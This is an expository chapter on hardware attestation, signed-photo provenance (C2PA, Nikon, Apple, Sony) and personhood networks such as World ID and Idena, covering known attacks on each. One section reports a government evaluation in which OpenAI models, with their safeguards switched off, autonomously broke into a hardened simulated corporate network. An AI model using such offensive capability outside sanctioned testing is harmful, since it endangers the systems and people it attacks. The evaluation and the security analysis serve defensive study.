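The risk is different when a verifier uses the key as evidence about its owner. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) explains that an attacker could recover the attestation key itself and create a fraudulent YubiKey that attests as genuine. The need for physical access offers no protection here, because the attacker can buy a YubiKey. The result also undermines Meunier's argument for Cloudflare's scheme, that an attacker can produce attestations no faster than a security key can sign, because that limit holds only while the attestation key stays inside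 the chip.

Skill is also a weaker barrier than it first appears. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports that the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks using equipment built in its own laboratory, so the finding did not depend on one person's unique ability. The reproduction does not show what an amateur could do, because NCC Group employs specialists and knew that the attack worked.

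Yubico learned of the flaw on 19 April 2024, released keys with its own cryptographic library on 21 May, and published the advisory on 3 September. Keys already sold kept the flaw because Yubico does not allow updates to their software, which it says could introduce new weaknesses. It rated the severity as moderate and offered no replacement programme. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reports the same flaw in another maker's keys, so using a second brand was not enough to avoid it.

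Server processors have had a similar problem. They offer enclaves, which are protected areas meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner and which can attest to the software they run. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and recovered secret keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD processors, including keys that Intel's system uses for attestation. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind.

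TEE.fail matters to any human-presence system that processes faces or counts people in a server enclave. Attestation from such an enclave is strong evidence that an outside intruder has not compromised it, but weaker evidence that whoever houses the server has not. TEE.fail did not target phones or security keys, so it is not evidence that those chips fail.

### AI as a finder of flaws

People found all of the flaws described so far, but AI systems now find some on their own. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It had asked the two OpenAI models to break into the hardest simulated company network it had built, which the designers had hardened and given no deliberate way in. Both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, and did original security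 research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. The models attacked computers on a network, so the test does not show that a model can extract a key from a chip. Someone would still have to hold the chip and take the measurements, although a model could help with the analysis.

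But an attestation system has many parts outside the chip. Manufacturers handle keys in factories, servers issue certificates, and verifiers run software that reads them. The leaked Android keys came from careless handling, and the flaws in *Breaking Chains* were in software. AI makes weaknesses like these easier to find for both attackers and defenders, but defenders can search their own systems first and repair all their servers at once.

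Flaws in the cryptography itself would be harder to repair. Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses of this kind on 5 December. They have not named the algorithms, so their statement is not evidence that phone or security-key signatures are broken. It does give organisations a reason to check how quickly they could change algorithms. Both companies have brought forward their own move to the newer post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027.

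### Why sold hardware is slow to change

A company can replace the algorithm on its servers with a software update, but a phone or security key is limited to the algorithms that its chip supports. The device's attestation key may also be permanent. The owner of a YubiKey with old software can get the repaired version only by replacing the YubiKey, and must then register the new one with each site.

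In a planned replacement of Android's root certificate, Google began issuing certificates under a new root in February 2026, and phones with remote provisioning moved to it completely by 10 April. A verifier that had not added the new root by then would reject most modern Android phones, according to Bayton, an Android specialist. Older phones with factory-installed keys cannot switch and will use the previous root indefinitely, so verifiers have to trust both.

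The new root uses an elliptic-curve signature, which is not among the post-quantum standards. Google plans to add a key that uses ML-DSA, one of those standards, but its documentation gives no date. That key would protect the top of the chain, but each phone's own key would still use an algorithm that its chip supports. A chain could therefore begin with a post-quantum signature and end with an older one, and an attacker who could forge the older signature would not need to attack the root.

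How quickly new hardware replaces old depends on how long people keep their phones. If every phone lasted *L* years and owners replaced them at a steady rate, the share of phones in use that predate a change would be 1 − *t*/*L* after *t* years. With a five-year lifetime, 60% of phones would still have the old hardware after two years. This estimate is optimistic for defenders because it assumes that every phone sold after the change has the new hardware, whereas remote provisioning reached new Android phones gradually.

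During that time, a verifier has to choose whether to accept old devices. If it accepts them, an attacker can use or imitate one, and the newer phones' better protection does not help. If it rejects them, it turns away genuine people, and those with the oldest phones are often the least able to buy another.

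## Security research on cameras that sign their photographs

The secure hardware that attests a phone can also sign the phone's photographs, and some professional cameras now sign theirs. A signature does not prove that an event happened or that a person was there, because researchers have got both phones and cameras to sign AI-generated pictures, and even a device that works perfectly can sign a photograph of a screen.

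### How a phone signs a picture

Most makers follow *Content Credentials*, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Provenance means the history of a file. The camera attaches to each picture a set of statements, called assertions, about such things as the capture device and later edits. It combines these into a claim and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which is usually stored inside the image file.

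The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 attaches these credentials to every photo. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how this works. For each photo, the phone's security chip creates a key pair that signs only that photo. The phone sends an attestation to Google's certificate authority, which uses it to confirm that the request comes from the registered camera app on a genuine phone with certified software. The authority then issues a certificate for the public key *pk*. Because every photo has its own key, nobody can use the keys to link a photo a reporter publishes under her name to one she publishes anonymously.

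Write *m* for the image data, H for the hash function and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for the assertions. One assertion holds the hash of the image, and the claim *c* holds the hashes of all the assertions:

*a*₁ = H(*m*), *c* = (H(*a*₁), …, H(*a*ₙ)), σ = Sign(*sk*, *c*).

Verification software recomputes the picture's hashes, so the check fails if someone has painted a car out of the street. The software then verifies σ with *pk* and follows the certificate to an authority on C2PA's Trust List. According to C2PA (2025), any organisation that runs a certificate authority can join the list if it meets the group's policy.

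Certificates expire, so the phone also adds a trusted timestamp, a signed record that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. A Pixel 10 can make one offline, using a clock that the phone's owner cannot set.

### A correct signature on a misleading picture

Suppose a second reporter stays at home, displays an AI-generated picture of a flood on a television, and photographs the screen with the same model of phone. The manifest records that a Pixel 10 took the picture on Tuesday at 14:02 and that nobody has edited it. Every entry is true, but because of the analog hole, a reader would be wrong to conclude that a street flooded on Tuesday.

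C2PA's security document describes almost exactly this case, in which someone photographs a picture on a high-definition television. It calls the result "technically valid and realistic" and classes the problem as an attack on human assumptions rather than a technical attack. That classification is fair, since the signature meets all the standard's requirements. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis discussed below, distinguishes provenance from authenticity, meaning whether a file's content truthfully represents events, and criticizes some advocates for promoting C2PA as if it supplied both. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same distinction for signed assertions in general.

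### The Nikon Z6III

The television photograph does not involve a camera fault, but in September 2025 a photographer found a camera that would sign pictures it had not taken.

Nikon introduced its Authenticity Service on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. The Z6III, with firmware 2.00, was the first Nikon camera to support it. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon discovered a flaw that let a Z6III sign a picture from a camera that had no credentials. Nikon confirmed a technical issue on 4 September, and *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (Nikon Rumors, 2025) reproduced the company's suspension notice a day later.

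According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack then obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated image, so it had none of the traces that a photograph of a screen might show.

Later in September, Nikon emailed the service's users to say it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. It wrote that credentials on pictures already taken were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". The decision covered honest photographers' genuine pictures as well as Horshack's false ones.

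The false pictures still passed because the common checking tools could detect revoked certificates but did not do so by default. When someone switched the check on, Horshack's pictures failed. Cameras that already held a certificate could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could, and asked the developers of one tool to turn the revocation check on by default.

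In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues reported in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that checking tools still disagreed. One of Adobe's tools accepted the signature on an AI image from the Z6III, while another tool rejected it. Neither displayed the revocation, which the researchers date to November 2025, two months after Nikon's email. The service was still switched off on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

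The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011) reproduces a notice about reports that an earlier Nikon product could pass altered pictures as unchanged. The 2025 case differs from the leaked Android keys because nobody needed to copy a key out of the camera, whose own software used the key to sign the wrong picture.

### Weaknesses in the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the forensics firm Hacker Factor analysed version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, several checking tools and the programme that certifies products. Their work included a formal analysis, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for runs that break its security goals. They conclude that the standard does not meet even its own two goals of detecting tampering with the credentials and with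 the protected part of the file.

Revocation is the most serious weakness. The specification makes checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional to protect privacy, and permits the check only through an online query about that certificate. It forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which Google uses for Android attestation keys. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists protect privacy better than queries. An online query can reveal which photograph a person is checking, but downloading a whole list does not.

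Someone can also replace a recording's timestamp without the checking tool noticing, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed claim refers to the timestamp. In an example from C2PA's security document, a person makes a statement on camera before an important event, and a new timestamp makes the statement appear to have come after it. If the timestamp service is honest, a replacement can only make a recording look newer, since the service stamps the current time. The recording must then have been made by the date shown, but it could be much older.

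The image hash can also leave out part of the file, called the exclusion range, so that a photographer can later remove sensitive details such as a location. The Pixel 10 Pro stored its location data there. The researchers changed the location in one picture, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They also found that a picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot project passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA's security document states that manifests can remain valid indefinitely after a certificate expires, but this depends on the timestamp, which is optional.

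Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the others.

### What a high rating means

C2PA certifies products at two assurance levels. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a higher level means more confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. The certificate used to sign each picture records the level, so a newspaper could accept only Level 2. Applicants supply diagrams and documents about their product's security, including how it makes and stores keys. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme relies largely on makers' own reports and examines neither the product's source code nor how it works.

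The Pixel's camera app reached Level 2, the highest, in September 2025. Lynch and Hanna noted then that the security of any claim still depends on the app and the operating system being intact and up to date. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published on 25 August 2026, Buchanan presented an AI-generated image carrying valid credentials from that app. He had notified the companies concerned at least 90 days earlier. He argues that they cannot realistically fix the problem on Android, partly because language models now help people find flaws faster than Google can distribute patches.

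The demonstration shows that a false picture can carry a Level 2 certificate, and a newspaper that had adopted the Level 2 rule would have accepted this one. A single demonstration does not show how many forged pictures are in circulation. C2PA's threat model offers limited help here because it treats attacks that bypass the security of other companies' technology as out of scope and does not estimate how likely any attack is.

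### Signing inside the sensor

C2PA's security document describes an attacker who inserts false data between the lens and the signing step, so that the camera signs a fake. To reduce this risk, *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a design in which the sensor proves its identity to the phone and sends the picture over an encrypted path to a protected part of the processor, which signs it. The manifest, in ordinary C2PA format, would record that the picture had taken this path.

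Apple (2026) went further in September with Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that does not rely on C2PA. The user restarts the camera sensor in a special state that makes it sign the raw pixel data before the operating system receives it. The phone's security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom. Apple calls the result a digital negative. If the photographer wants to publish it, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture using software that experts can inspect, and sign that picture with Apple's key.

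Gregory (2026) adds in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor creates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. Gregory works at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has argued for such cameras for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He considers this the most reliable capture method so far.

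Apple can also revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, because "no security system is perfect" (Apple, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). All published Reference Images carry the same Apple signature, so Apple can do this without revealing which pictures came from the same phone. Apple can also refuse to sign a suspicious negative, because the final check happens on servers it controls. Nikon could not do this, because its cameras signed the finished pictures themselves.

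None of this addresses photographs of a television screen. Apple promises that a Reference Image is a real photograph, taken by a real iPhone sensor at a specific time, and a photograph of a television meets that description. Developers raised this objection online, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). According to Gregory, Apple runs an AI model over the raw data to judge whether it has the physical characteristics expected of an Apple sensor. Data from a photographed screen should have them, since an Apple sensor produced it. Apple's paper does not specify whether the model also looks for signs of a screen, although apps for trusted photography have done so for some time.

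### Measuring depth

Sony responds by recording whether the subject was flat. The camera stores depth information alongside the signature, according to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*. Pageau (2026) reported in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* that Sony opened Camera Verify, previously in a trial version, to individual photographers in December 2026, and that they can now share the result of a check as a web page.

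The simplest way to measure depth compares two views taken a short distance apart. If the viewpoint moves sideways by *b*, a point at distance *Z* shifts in the picture by *fb*/*Z*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Two points at distances *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ therefore shift by amounts that differ by

*fb*(1/*Z*₁ − 1/*Z*₂).

With *f* = 3,000 pixels and *b* = 1 centimetre, a person two metres away shifts by 15 pixels and the wall four metres away by 7.5, a difference that is easy to measure. On a television facing the camera, the person and the wall are equally far from the lens, so the difference is zero. The television's brightness and sharpness do not affect this calculation, so better displays should not weaken a depth check as long as they remain flat.

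A depth check may also reject genuine pictures. By the same formula, two buildings 200 and 400 metres away would differ by 0.075 pixels, which is hard to tell from zero. A poster or a page of a contract is flat to begin with. The check therefore suits a portrait or a crowd better than a skyline.

Sony claims on the web page for its *Camera Authenticity Solution* that the technology "can verify" a three-dimensional subject. To rely on that capability, a newspaper would need to know how often photographs of screens pass and how often genuine scenes fail. Sony's service for photographers also covers only still images, which limits its use for face checks that rely on video.

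### Detecting photographs of screens

Software can instead look for the marks that a screen leaves in a photograph. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) tests a detector for messaging apps, meant to stop people from using a second phone to photograph a private picture on the first phone's screen and forward the copy. The detector looks for moiré (the wavy pattern that appears when a camera's pixel grid overlaps a screen's), blurred edges and uneven brightness. It classified 98.89% of test pictures correctly across several devices and settings, compared with about 94.2% for a standard image-recognition network.

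As with face checks, false alarms matter most when fakes are rare. If both error rates were 1.11% and one signed picture in a hundred were a photograph of a screen, more than half the flagged pictures would be genuine. An editor could therefore use the detector to choose pictures for closer inspection, but not to reject them automatically.

The paper reports that high-quality photographs of modern OLED screens remain a limitation and that the training set needs to be larger and more varied. It does not test the detector against people who deliberately try to fool it, and leaves that to future work. The three marks come from the display and the second photograph, so a better image generator would not remove them, but a better display could weaken them. The 98.89% result therefore applies to the screens tested, and it may fall as people replace those screens.

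A signing camera could help such a detector. Software may remove fine patterns like moiré when it smooths and compresses a picture, but Apple's digital negative keeps the sensor data from before either step. Apple could check that data for signs of a screen without changing the phone.

A camera could also compare its picture with readings from other sensors. For example, if a motion sensor records that the phone moved, nearby objects should shift more in the picture than distant ones. With coded lighting, a lamp varies in a pattern that only the verifier knows, and the verifier looks for that pattern in the picture. This requires control over the lighting, so it could suit a press conference or a bank's video call but not a street during a flood. For both methods, researchers would need to measure the same two error rates as for a depth check, in tests with people trying to defeat them.

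### What signing adds to proof of presence

For a bank that checks faces remotely, the main benefit of a signing camera is protection against injection. If the bank accepts only pictures that the sensor has signed, a fraudster can't replace the camera's data with a prepared video unless the signing system fails. The fraudster has to put the fake in front of a real lens instead, so the bank still needs a liveness check, but only against these presentation attacks.

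The bank also needs to know that the photo is recent. Apple's phones request a signed time token about every 15 minutes on average and attach the latest one to each Reference Image, which proves that the photo is no older than that token. A second token, requested after the photo is taken, proves that the photo is no newer than the second token. A bank that asks for a selfie at 10:00 could require a first token issued after 10:00, but the customer might have to wait several minutes for one. That wait would be awkward during a login, and the developers InfoQ describes also questioned whether identity checks are the right use for the feature.

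Signed photos do not help a site count people. Google uses a new key for each photo and Apple gives every published photo the same signature, both to prevent outsiders from linking one person's photos. A site that received ten signed selfies could not tell from the signatures whether they came from ten phones or one.

Even when the subject of a signed photograph might be a screen, the signature reliably gives the latest date by which the pictured content existed. If a company denies that a leaked document existed before a court case, a signed photograph of it from the previous year is good evidence against the company. The earliest possible date is much less useful because it applies only to when the photograph was taken, and the scene on the screen may be decades old.

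The record of edits also survives, so a viewer can compare a published picture with its Reference Image and see what the photographer removed. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations a similar service for two of its professional cameras. It covers certificates, trusted timestamps and the history of each picture from capture onward. A newsroom that knows which photographer holds which camera can ask that person about a suspicious picture and stop using their work if they photographed a television. Apple's design gives up this accountability to protect photographers who would be in danger if identified.

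Verifiers can't yet insist on signed pictures, because hardly any pictures are signed. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a running count called *C2PA content credentials*, and had found manifests in 15 of the 6,845 images it had analysed by July 2026 (0.22%). C2PA does not protect against someone removing a manifest, and re-encoding a picture breaks the match with its hash even if the picture looks the same. A missing signature is therefore no evidence that a picture is fake.

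## Personhood networks observed in use

Several networks are designed to count people, which signed photographs cannot do, and some have had real users for years. The best known is World, formerly Worldcoin, which launched in 2023. Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, develops it. Researchers have published a study of who controlled the accounts on Idena, a smaller network.

### From an iris to a proof

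To get a World ID, a person visits an Orb, a spherical scanner that photographs the face and both irises. Software on the Orb uses infrared and colour sensors to check that a living person is there, according to Dock's *Inside World ID*, a company's notes on a talk by the head of World ID. The team built its own hardware because it wanted a trusted camera that signs its output. Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code* reports that a secure chip holds the signing key and is cryptographically paired with the Orb's processor during manufacture.

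The Orb then turns the pictures into an iris code. Two pictures of one eye rarely produce identical codes, because the light and the eyelids vary, so iris systems usually measure the share of digits that differ:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = (positions where *x* and *y* differ) / (positions compared).

If *d* is below a threshold *t*, the system treats the two codes as the same person. It has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If two strangers' codes match by chance with probability *q*, the probability of wrongly turning away a newcomer when *N* people have enrolled is

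1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ ≈ *Nq*.

To keep wrongful rejections under 1%, *q* must stay below about one in 1.8 billion with 18 million people enrolled, and below one in 100 billion with a billion enrolled. Lowering *t* reduces *q* but also makes it easier to enrol twice, because a poor second picture can make the person's two codes differ too much to match.

World splits the stored iris codes among several parties, which compare them using multi-party computation so that no single party can read them. For example, the system can replace a digit with three random-looking numbers that add up to it and give one to each party. World DAO notes in an older white paper that letting anyone run the comparison would require making the iris codes public. The count therefore depends on a selected group of operators.

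After a successful scan, the person's phone holds a private key that belongs to an enrolled human. To use the key, the phone makes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty right answers therefore convince the friend that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

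World's version needs no conversation. World DAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes how a site supplies its own identifier and the name of an action, such as opening an account. Call this pair *c* and the user's private key *sk*. The phone computes a marker

ν = H(*c*, *sk*)

and proves that it knows an enrolled person's key from which it computed ν. The site checks the proof and looks for ν among the markers it has already seen. A second attempt to open an account produces the same ν, so the site can refuse it. Another site has a different *c* and so receives a different marker. A site can also add a message, such as a vote, that the proof then covers, which gives a form of action binding.

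A valid proof shows only that whoever made it had access to a verified human's key. World DAO overstates this when it writes that the proof shows that "whoever initiated the transaction is a verified human being".

The formula would also fail to limit accounts if users could change keys freely, because a new *sk* gives a new ν. World ID 4.0, which World released in April 2026, lets people use several devices, replace keys and recover lost accounts, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. The code documentation in World Foundation's *world id primitives* now defines the marker as a one-time identifier derived from the user, the site and the action. The limit holds only if the part that represents the user stays the same when keys change. The European wallets that Porcelli examined lack this property, since a user can replace a pseudonym.

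Some World IDs involve no iris scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* describes three levels of verification: a selfie, a government identity document and an Orb scan. Each business chooses the level it requires, so a forum that accepts selfies is not protected by the iris comparison.

### Users, partners and a new strategy

Axios reports that Tools for Humanity counted about 17.9 million people in its network in April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. By late May, the counter on the company's website had reached 18,038,855. If both figures are accurate, the network gained about 140,000 people in six weeks, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach its original goal of a billion. Proof of Talk, a conference organiser, reviewed the field in September 2026 and found no personhood network with an independently audited user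 count.

Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* gives a much larger figure, 450 million users, which is probably the number of times people used their credentials. In April, the company's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, put credential uses at 150 million, or about eight per person, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*.

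In April the company also announced or extended arrangements with several businesses. Zoom planned to use World ID to counter impersonation in video calls, and DocuSign was testing it for signatures. Tinder was extending a Japanese trial to the United States, and the investment firm VanEck was trying an Orb in its office. World was also working with Okta and Vercel on ways to confirm that a person had approved an AI system's action.

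Tools for Humanity changed its strategy in June, deciding to charge businesses that verify users while keeping the service free for users. It plans to concentrate on the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea, reduce its presence in most other markets, and adapt the Orb for self-service. The company also laid off staff. Gil (2026) notes in *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* that the company had missed the billion-person goal. The chief information security officer and the chief legal and privacy officer had left in the preceding months, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

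PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reports new funding in July. On 18 October, the Zoom check became available to all of Zoom's business customers. The launch came with products for banks, but Abrams (2026) found in *World launches World ID suite for banks* that World named no bank that had started using them. Its first partners include Bain Capital and Pantera Capital. Pantera and Bain's crypto arm had bought World's cryptocurrency, so their participation is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unconnected firm would be.

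According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), the Zoom check compares a signed picture, taken by the Orb at enrolment and kept on the user's phone, with a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears beside the person's video. The check therefore adds evidence of current presence, which the basic credential lacks.

One successful check keeps the badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. Unless the software repeats the check, someone who takes over the account an hour later could appear with a badge for the next 23 hours. Matt Moynahan, who runs the rival company GetReal Security, criticises World ID as a "point-in-time verification system". World replies that version 4.0 lets a service confirm the same verified person is present throughout a session.

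World promotes the Zoom check by citing the Hong Kong fraud, in which fake colleagues deceived a finance worker. The check suits that case better than a test of the worker would, because the impostors presumably would have had no badges. But the check would have helped only if the company had enrolled the real colleagues and the worker had treated a missing badge as a reason to stop.

### Fooling the scanner

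A fake iris that the Orb accepted would be especially damaging because the attacker would need no accomplice. The comparison with enrolled codes checks only whether an iris is new, so it cannot detect an invented one. Detecting fakes depends on the liveness check and anyone supervising the scan.

The published audits mostly concern other parts of the system. World DAO's white paper reports that the security firms Nethermind and Least Authority audited the protocol and that the developers fixed 92.6% of the problems Nethermind found. World Foundation's *world-id-protocol* describes ongoing reviews, especially of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and zero-knowledge circuits. Passing these reviews would not show how often an Orb accepts a fake eye.

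Tools for Humanity has also published most of the Orb's software, which lets outsiders search it for flaws. When Blockworks reported the release, the company had not yet published the code for its phone app or its iris-comparison service. *The Orb's Eye* (Annett, Keagle and Giordano, 2025), an opinion essay from the US National Defense University, calls for mandatory, regular test attacks on the Orb's hardware and software.

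Such a test would need about 30,000 independent failed attempts to show that the Orb accepts fewer than one fake in 10,000. Even that rate might be too high for an unattended Orb, because nobody would stop an attacker from trying again.

### Compromising the scanner or its operator

An attacker who controls a genuine Orb can use its signature to make a false enrolment look real, without needing a convincing fake. In the known incident, hackers put malware on some Orb operators' devices and stole their logins, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*, which cites TechCrunch. The operators' accounts had no two-factor authentication. The company denied that the thieves accessed any biometric data, and CryptoSlate does not link the theft to any false World IDs.

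World DAO's white paper proposes several defences against dishonest operators. Anyone could report fraud, auditors could visit Orb locations, and the network could pay members of the public to check on operators. The paper notes that such payments need careful design because auditors and operators might collude.

It also proposes paying people to verify themselves again, which could expose invented users because they cannot turn up for a second scan. Suppose an Orb has 1,000 enrolled users and a fifth of genuine users accept the payment. If all of them are genuine, about 200 should return, give or take 25. If half were invented, only about 100 would return, far too few to be chance. The method would not catch an operator who added ten false users to a thousand real ones.

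The move to self-service removes an operator whom criminals could bribe or hack, but it also removes the person most likely to notice a customer holding something in front of the lens. An Orb in an office depends on the employer to control access.

### Buying a real person's credential

The best-documented failure is the sale of verified identities, which requires no technical attack. In 2023, people in China, where World did not operate, were buying them from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30, according to CryptoSlate, which relies on reports by BlockBeats and Gizmodo. The company replied that sellers were trading World IDs, not iris scans, and that it had identified only "a few hundred instances", which is a minimum because it counts only detected sales.

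At $30 each, a thousand identities would cost $30,000, but a buyer would still have to find a thousand willing sellers. The Blockworks opinion article *Worldcoin isn’t as bad as it sounds* argues that nothing in World's design can stop professionals from recruiting people on the ground. The iris comparison cannot detect the trade because every seller is a different real person.

The company announced two countermeasures. One replaced the fixed QR code used at sign-up with one that keeps changing. This makes the code harder to pass to someone elsewhere, but it does not stop a seller from enrolling on her own phone and then handing over the account.

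The other measure was a way to recover a lost World ID. If a seller can reclaim her identity by returning to an Orb, a buyer risks losing what he paid for, and she could sell it again. A buyer who expects this will pay less. The deterrent depends on sellers wanting their identities back and on how easily they can get to an Orb, and World now plans to scale back in most of its markets.

A fresh face check has a stronger effect because the buyer needs the seller each time. Without it, the $30 spread over *n* uses costs the buyer 30/*n* per use, which soon becomes negligible. The check raises this to 30/*n* + *f*, where *f* is whatever the seller charges to look into her phone. A willing seller can still pass, so the protection depends on how high *f* is, and it exists only where a service requires the check.

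### How pools took over Idena

This trade became organised on Idena, whose members all take short puzzle tests at the same time and earn cryptocurrency for taking part. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that operators paid other people to take the tests and controlled the resulting accounts. They describe the operators as puppeteers of less informed humans.

By May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of all the separate entities in the network, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and received almost 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

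These shares imply a minimum size for the pools. If the 23 entities were less than 0.6% of all entities, there were more than 3,800 entities in total. Each of the others had at least one account, and together they held at most about 60% of all accounts, so the network had at least about 6,350 accounts. The 23 therefore controlled an average of at least 110 accounts each, and the three largest at least 400 each.

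Pooled accounts also earned more. The 23 entities had 40% of the accounts and received 48% of the rewards, while everybody else had 60% of the accounts and received 52%, so a pooled account earned on average nearly 40% more than an independent one. Professional operators may have missed fewer tests, or their accounts may have been older.

The study counts entities instead of accounts, so it has to attribute accounts to common operators. Idena's blockchain publicly records accounts and rewards, but operators and members made their deals outside it. An operator who left no visible link between two accounts would look like two independent people, so the 40% is a minimum. The study could also err in the other direction if relatives or friends shared a service without giving up control.

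The figures describe one small network at one date and don't show how often pools form elsewhere. Berman held Idena's cryptocurrency, so she had a stake in the network, but that gave her a reason not to exaggerate its failure. Idena's incentives also matter, because it paid members repeatedly for passing tests, which gave operators a steady income to share with them.

The mechanism does not depend on puzzles, however, because the people in the pools were real and distinct. An iris scanner would have correctly accepted them all. Even with a rule of one account per person, three operators controlled nearly a fifth of Idena's network. Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish filtering out bots, which Idena largely achieved, from filtering out humans who act like bots. They conclude that the second task cannot be separated from preventing collusion.

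### Orders to stop scanning, delete codes or end payments

World paid people in cryptocurrency for enrolling, and regulators have objected to the payment, the iris scan and the storage of the iris codes. Their orders affect how well the network can count people.

Some orders stopped enrolment. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told the project to stop scanning in May 2024 because it considered the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In 2025, Thailand's data protection committee ordered a halt and the deletion of records from about 1.2 million residents, according to Proof of Talk. In February 2026, Spain's data protection agency formally warned the company about a planned restart, which it then postponed.

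Other decisions were based on the payments offered for enrolling. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court found that an offer of cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings had induced people to consent, and it ordered the deletion of data from more than 300,000 Kenyans. The Philippines' privacy commission reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, calling the tokens an "undue influence". Ending the payments would give people less reason to enrol on a stranger's behalf, but also less reason to enrol at all.

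After the network deletes a person's iris code, any Orb will treat her as new, so she can hold two credentials if her old one still works. The Thai and Kenyan deletion orders together cover about 1.5 million people, around 8% of the company's count if that count still includes them. World could cancel the old credentials if it can tell which ones belong to the deleted codes, but honest users would then lose theirs too.

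Bavaria's data protection authority issued the widest order on storage, telling the company to erase every iris code it had stored since the project began. The company appealed and asked for a ruling on whether its technology makes the codes anonymous under EU law. The network has to recognise returning people to stop them enrolling twice, so the codes must keep some link to a body even if nobody can trace them to a name. Annett and colleagues add that people cannot replace an iris the way they can replace a stolen password.

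### Vouching and government identity

Vouching networks avoid iris scans by having existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person. Proof of Talk describes them as the cheapest type to deploy, but members can collude or sell their vouches, and people with few contacts cannot join. The record of who vouched for whom also reveals people's relationships.

Limiting how many vouches each member can give does not solve the problem. Suppose admission takes *q* vouches and each member can give *v* in total. If *v* is at least *q*, a large enough group of colluders can still admit invented members without end, as in Douceur's result. If *v* is smaller, a group of *g* members can admit at most

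*gv* / (*q* − *v*)

newcomers. With *q* = 3 and *v* = 2, three colluders can admit no more than six invented people. But the same formula applies to honest members, so the whole network can never grow beyond three times its original size. A rule that counts vouches limits fraud and growth equally.

Governments already keep identity registers. India's Aadhaar system has about 1.45 billion reported enrolments, roughly 80 times World's count. Private services can build on such registers. Holonym Foundation (2026) describes a personhood check that reads the chip in a biometric passport and is free for three months or costs $3 for a year. The check can count people only if each person has one stable identifier, but someone with two nationalities may have two passports, and a renewed passport usually has a new number.

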